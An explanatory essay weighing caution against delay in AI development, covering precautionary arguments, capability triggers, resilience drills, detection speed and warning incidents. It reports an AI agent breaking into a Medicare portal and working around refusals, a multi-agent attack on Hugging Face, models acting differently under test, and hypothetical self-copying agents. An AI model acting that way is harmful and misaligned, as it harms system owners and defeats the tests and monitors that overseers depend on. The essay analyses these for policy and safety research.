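1. Some harms from AI could be irreversible, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems.
2. Nobody can learn from such a failure and do better next time.
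3. Since lists are incomplete, developers cannot rule out that a more capable model would cause one in a way nobody has described.
4. A developer that waits can still release the model later, but nobody can reverse the catastrophe.
5. Developers should therefore wait, or keep a safety margin, until they understand more.

Economists make a version of this argument that does not depend on catastrophe. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a wild area whose value is uncertain. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step than the average costs and benefits suggest, because waiting keeps both choices open.

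Caution can protect people from a danger that nobody has thought of. In September 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the drug regulator, repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects. By the time a German doctor raised the alarm in November 1961, the drug had harmed thousands of babies in other countries, but very few in the United States.

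The delay worked partly because other countries were already using the drug. If every country had waited, someone would have had to discover the danger through research. Similarly, a worldwide slowdown in AI would reveal unlisted risks only if people used the extra time to look for them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts this condition. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could not have learned much about such behaviour from them. He considers today's models very informative. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, he argues, researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

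He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's prediction, and he gives no calculation for it.

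*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for laws that include "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei's plan would let companies continue training models and has three parts: independent evaluators inside companies, common safety standards and limits on speed in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

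In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They did not ask for a pause either, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), they say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This is a modest request, because developing these tools does not commit anyone to using them.

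### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people. In 1981, the US drug regulator approved timolol for people who had survived a heart attack, and estimated that it could prevent 7,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Critics of slow approvals replied that each year of waiting had therefore caused about that many deaths. Those deaths were also irreversible, although nobody could identify which patients had died because of the delay.

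Amodei takes this cost seriously. He hopes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. For him, the question is how much safety a delay would gain. Waiting is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of disaster × deaths in the disaster > deaths caused by the delay.

Suppose a year's delay would cause 10,000 deaths because new medicines arrive later. If the disaster would kill 1 million people, the delay has to reduce its probability by more than 1 percentage point. If it would kill 100 million, a reduction of just over 0.01 points is enough. People who worry about extinction can therefore justify a long delay with a very small reduction in risk.

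That makes the formula easy to misuse. Nobody can measure how much a delay reduces an unlisted risk, and if the imagined disaster is large enough, the same reasoning could justify another year's delay every year. A cautious policy therefore needs a condition for moving ahead. Amodei's plan outlines one, in which companies would continue once they had taken adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators had confirmed it, though what counts as "adequate" is still open.

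Waiting could even do more harm than good if less careful developers took the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem for companies. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each gains an advantage by racing, whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement they both race.

Countries have a similar problem, because it is hard to ask a rival to slow down while promising to stay ahead of it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's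 state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Some people think Amodei is not cautious enough. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He argues that the company encourages others to race by trying to lead the industry. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules it already follows, which is a reason to want outsiders to check its proposals but doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

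### Acting too early or too late

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". An early rule for chatbots, for example, could have made companies check every answer for offensive language and still done nothing about an agent that breaks into a government website.

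The dilemma is most serious for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. A ministry does not need much evidence before it asks water companies to practise working without software, because the practice would be useful in many emergencies and can stop at any time. It should require much more evidence before it permanently bans a type of AI model.

A government can also decide in advance what would make it act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends setting triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems that can complete weeks-long software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The evidence should suit the decision. Safety measures should respond to what models can do, while changes to job training can wait for effects on employment. If progress is very fast, annual assessments would reveal too late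 that a trigger had been met.

Triggers based on capabilities can help with unlisted risks, since they do not require anyone to know what a more capable model would do wrong. But someone must choose the right capability to measure, and measuring it becomes harder if models behave differently under observation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

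### Are surprises survivable?

People who emphasise resilience generally expect society to survive the surprises AI brings, while people who emphasise caution fear that it might not survive one of them. Some evidence supports the first view. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Ten days later, the company said about 99% of the affected systems were working again.

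This was close to the faulty update in the ministry's example, and society recovered. But technicians could still travel, talk to one another and repair machines by hand. A failure that also disabled phones and fuel supplies would be much harder to recover from. Past survival is also limited evidence about rare disasters. Even if a disaster that humanity could not recover from had a 3% chance of happening each year, we would have about a 5% chance of getting through a century without one.

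Governments can collect better data on infrastructure failures. A water company could switch off its AI model on a quiet day, with engineers ready to restart it, and measure how long staff take to restore the supply by hand. If the local hospital's tank lasts two days, the hospital can get through a failure that takes six hours to fix, but not one that takes a week. The drill should include other services that use the same model, because their staff may need the same engineers.

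No drill can show that humanity would survive an engineered pandemic or an AI system that resists control. Researchers can test parts of those scenarios, such as how quickly a country can produce a vaccine or whether a developer can shut down every copy of a model. Failures in these tests strengthen the case for caution, but some doubt remains even if every part passes, because a real opponent could do something the tests did not include.

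### Does anyone notice in time?

An early warning is useful only if people can respond faster than the harm spreads. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after only 78 minutes, but millions of computers had already crashed. In another case, hackers hid malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds. Customers began installing the updates in March 2020, and up to 18,000 had done so before anyone exposed the code in December.

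The Medicare break-in did not spread, so OpenAI's slowness did little damage. Suppose instead that an AI agent copied itself to new computers and the number of copies doubled every week. After two days there would be about 22% more copies than at the start. After 54 days, the time OpenAI took to record the Medicare incident, there would be about 210 times as many, and defenders would face a different problem from the one they could have fixed in June.

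Records of detection times are biased because they include only detected incidents. A company could get a less biased measure by planting harmless test incidents among its agents' activities without telling the monitoring staff. If the staff find 45 of 50 within an hour, early warning looks promising for incidents of that kind. If they find only 10, or take a month, the company should depend more on limiting what its agents can access. Outsiders should design some of the tests, since a monitoring team may be good at finding only the kinds of incident it has already imagined.

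### Do small failures resemble large ones?

Australian officials called the Medicare case minor, and its direct effects were small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister's complaint that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". An agent that behaved the same way while controlling a power station could do far more harm. Amodei makes a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face, which he thinks could have been catastrophic if the AI involved had been more capable.

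A small failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977 was an almost perfect warning of the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later. The two plants had reactors from the same manufacturer. At Davis-Besse, a relief valve stuck open and operators switched off pumps that they needed, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer pressed for clearer instructions to other plants, but these did not go out before the Three Mile Island accident.

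Small failures can also be misleading. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. But the rate of injuries such as slips and hurt hands was almost no guide to whether a tower full of fuel would overflow.

A small failure is therefore most informative about a large one when both have the same mechanism. The Medicare case is a useful warning about agents that work around refusals, but we can learn little from it about the risk of ten banks relying on the same model. Gradual disempowerment might produce no recognisable small failures, since each step could look like an ordinary business decision.

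Researchers could test this by checking whether each serious AI incident had an earlier minor one with the same mechanism. If they found one in eight cases out of ten, reporting minor incidents would deserve a lot of funding, but if they found one in only two, resilience and caution would deserve more of it. Somebody would have to record the minor incidents and their mechanisms before the serious ones happened, in a database open to people outside the companies, so that researchers weren't identifying warnings only in hindsight.
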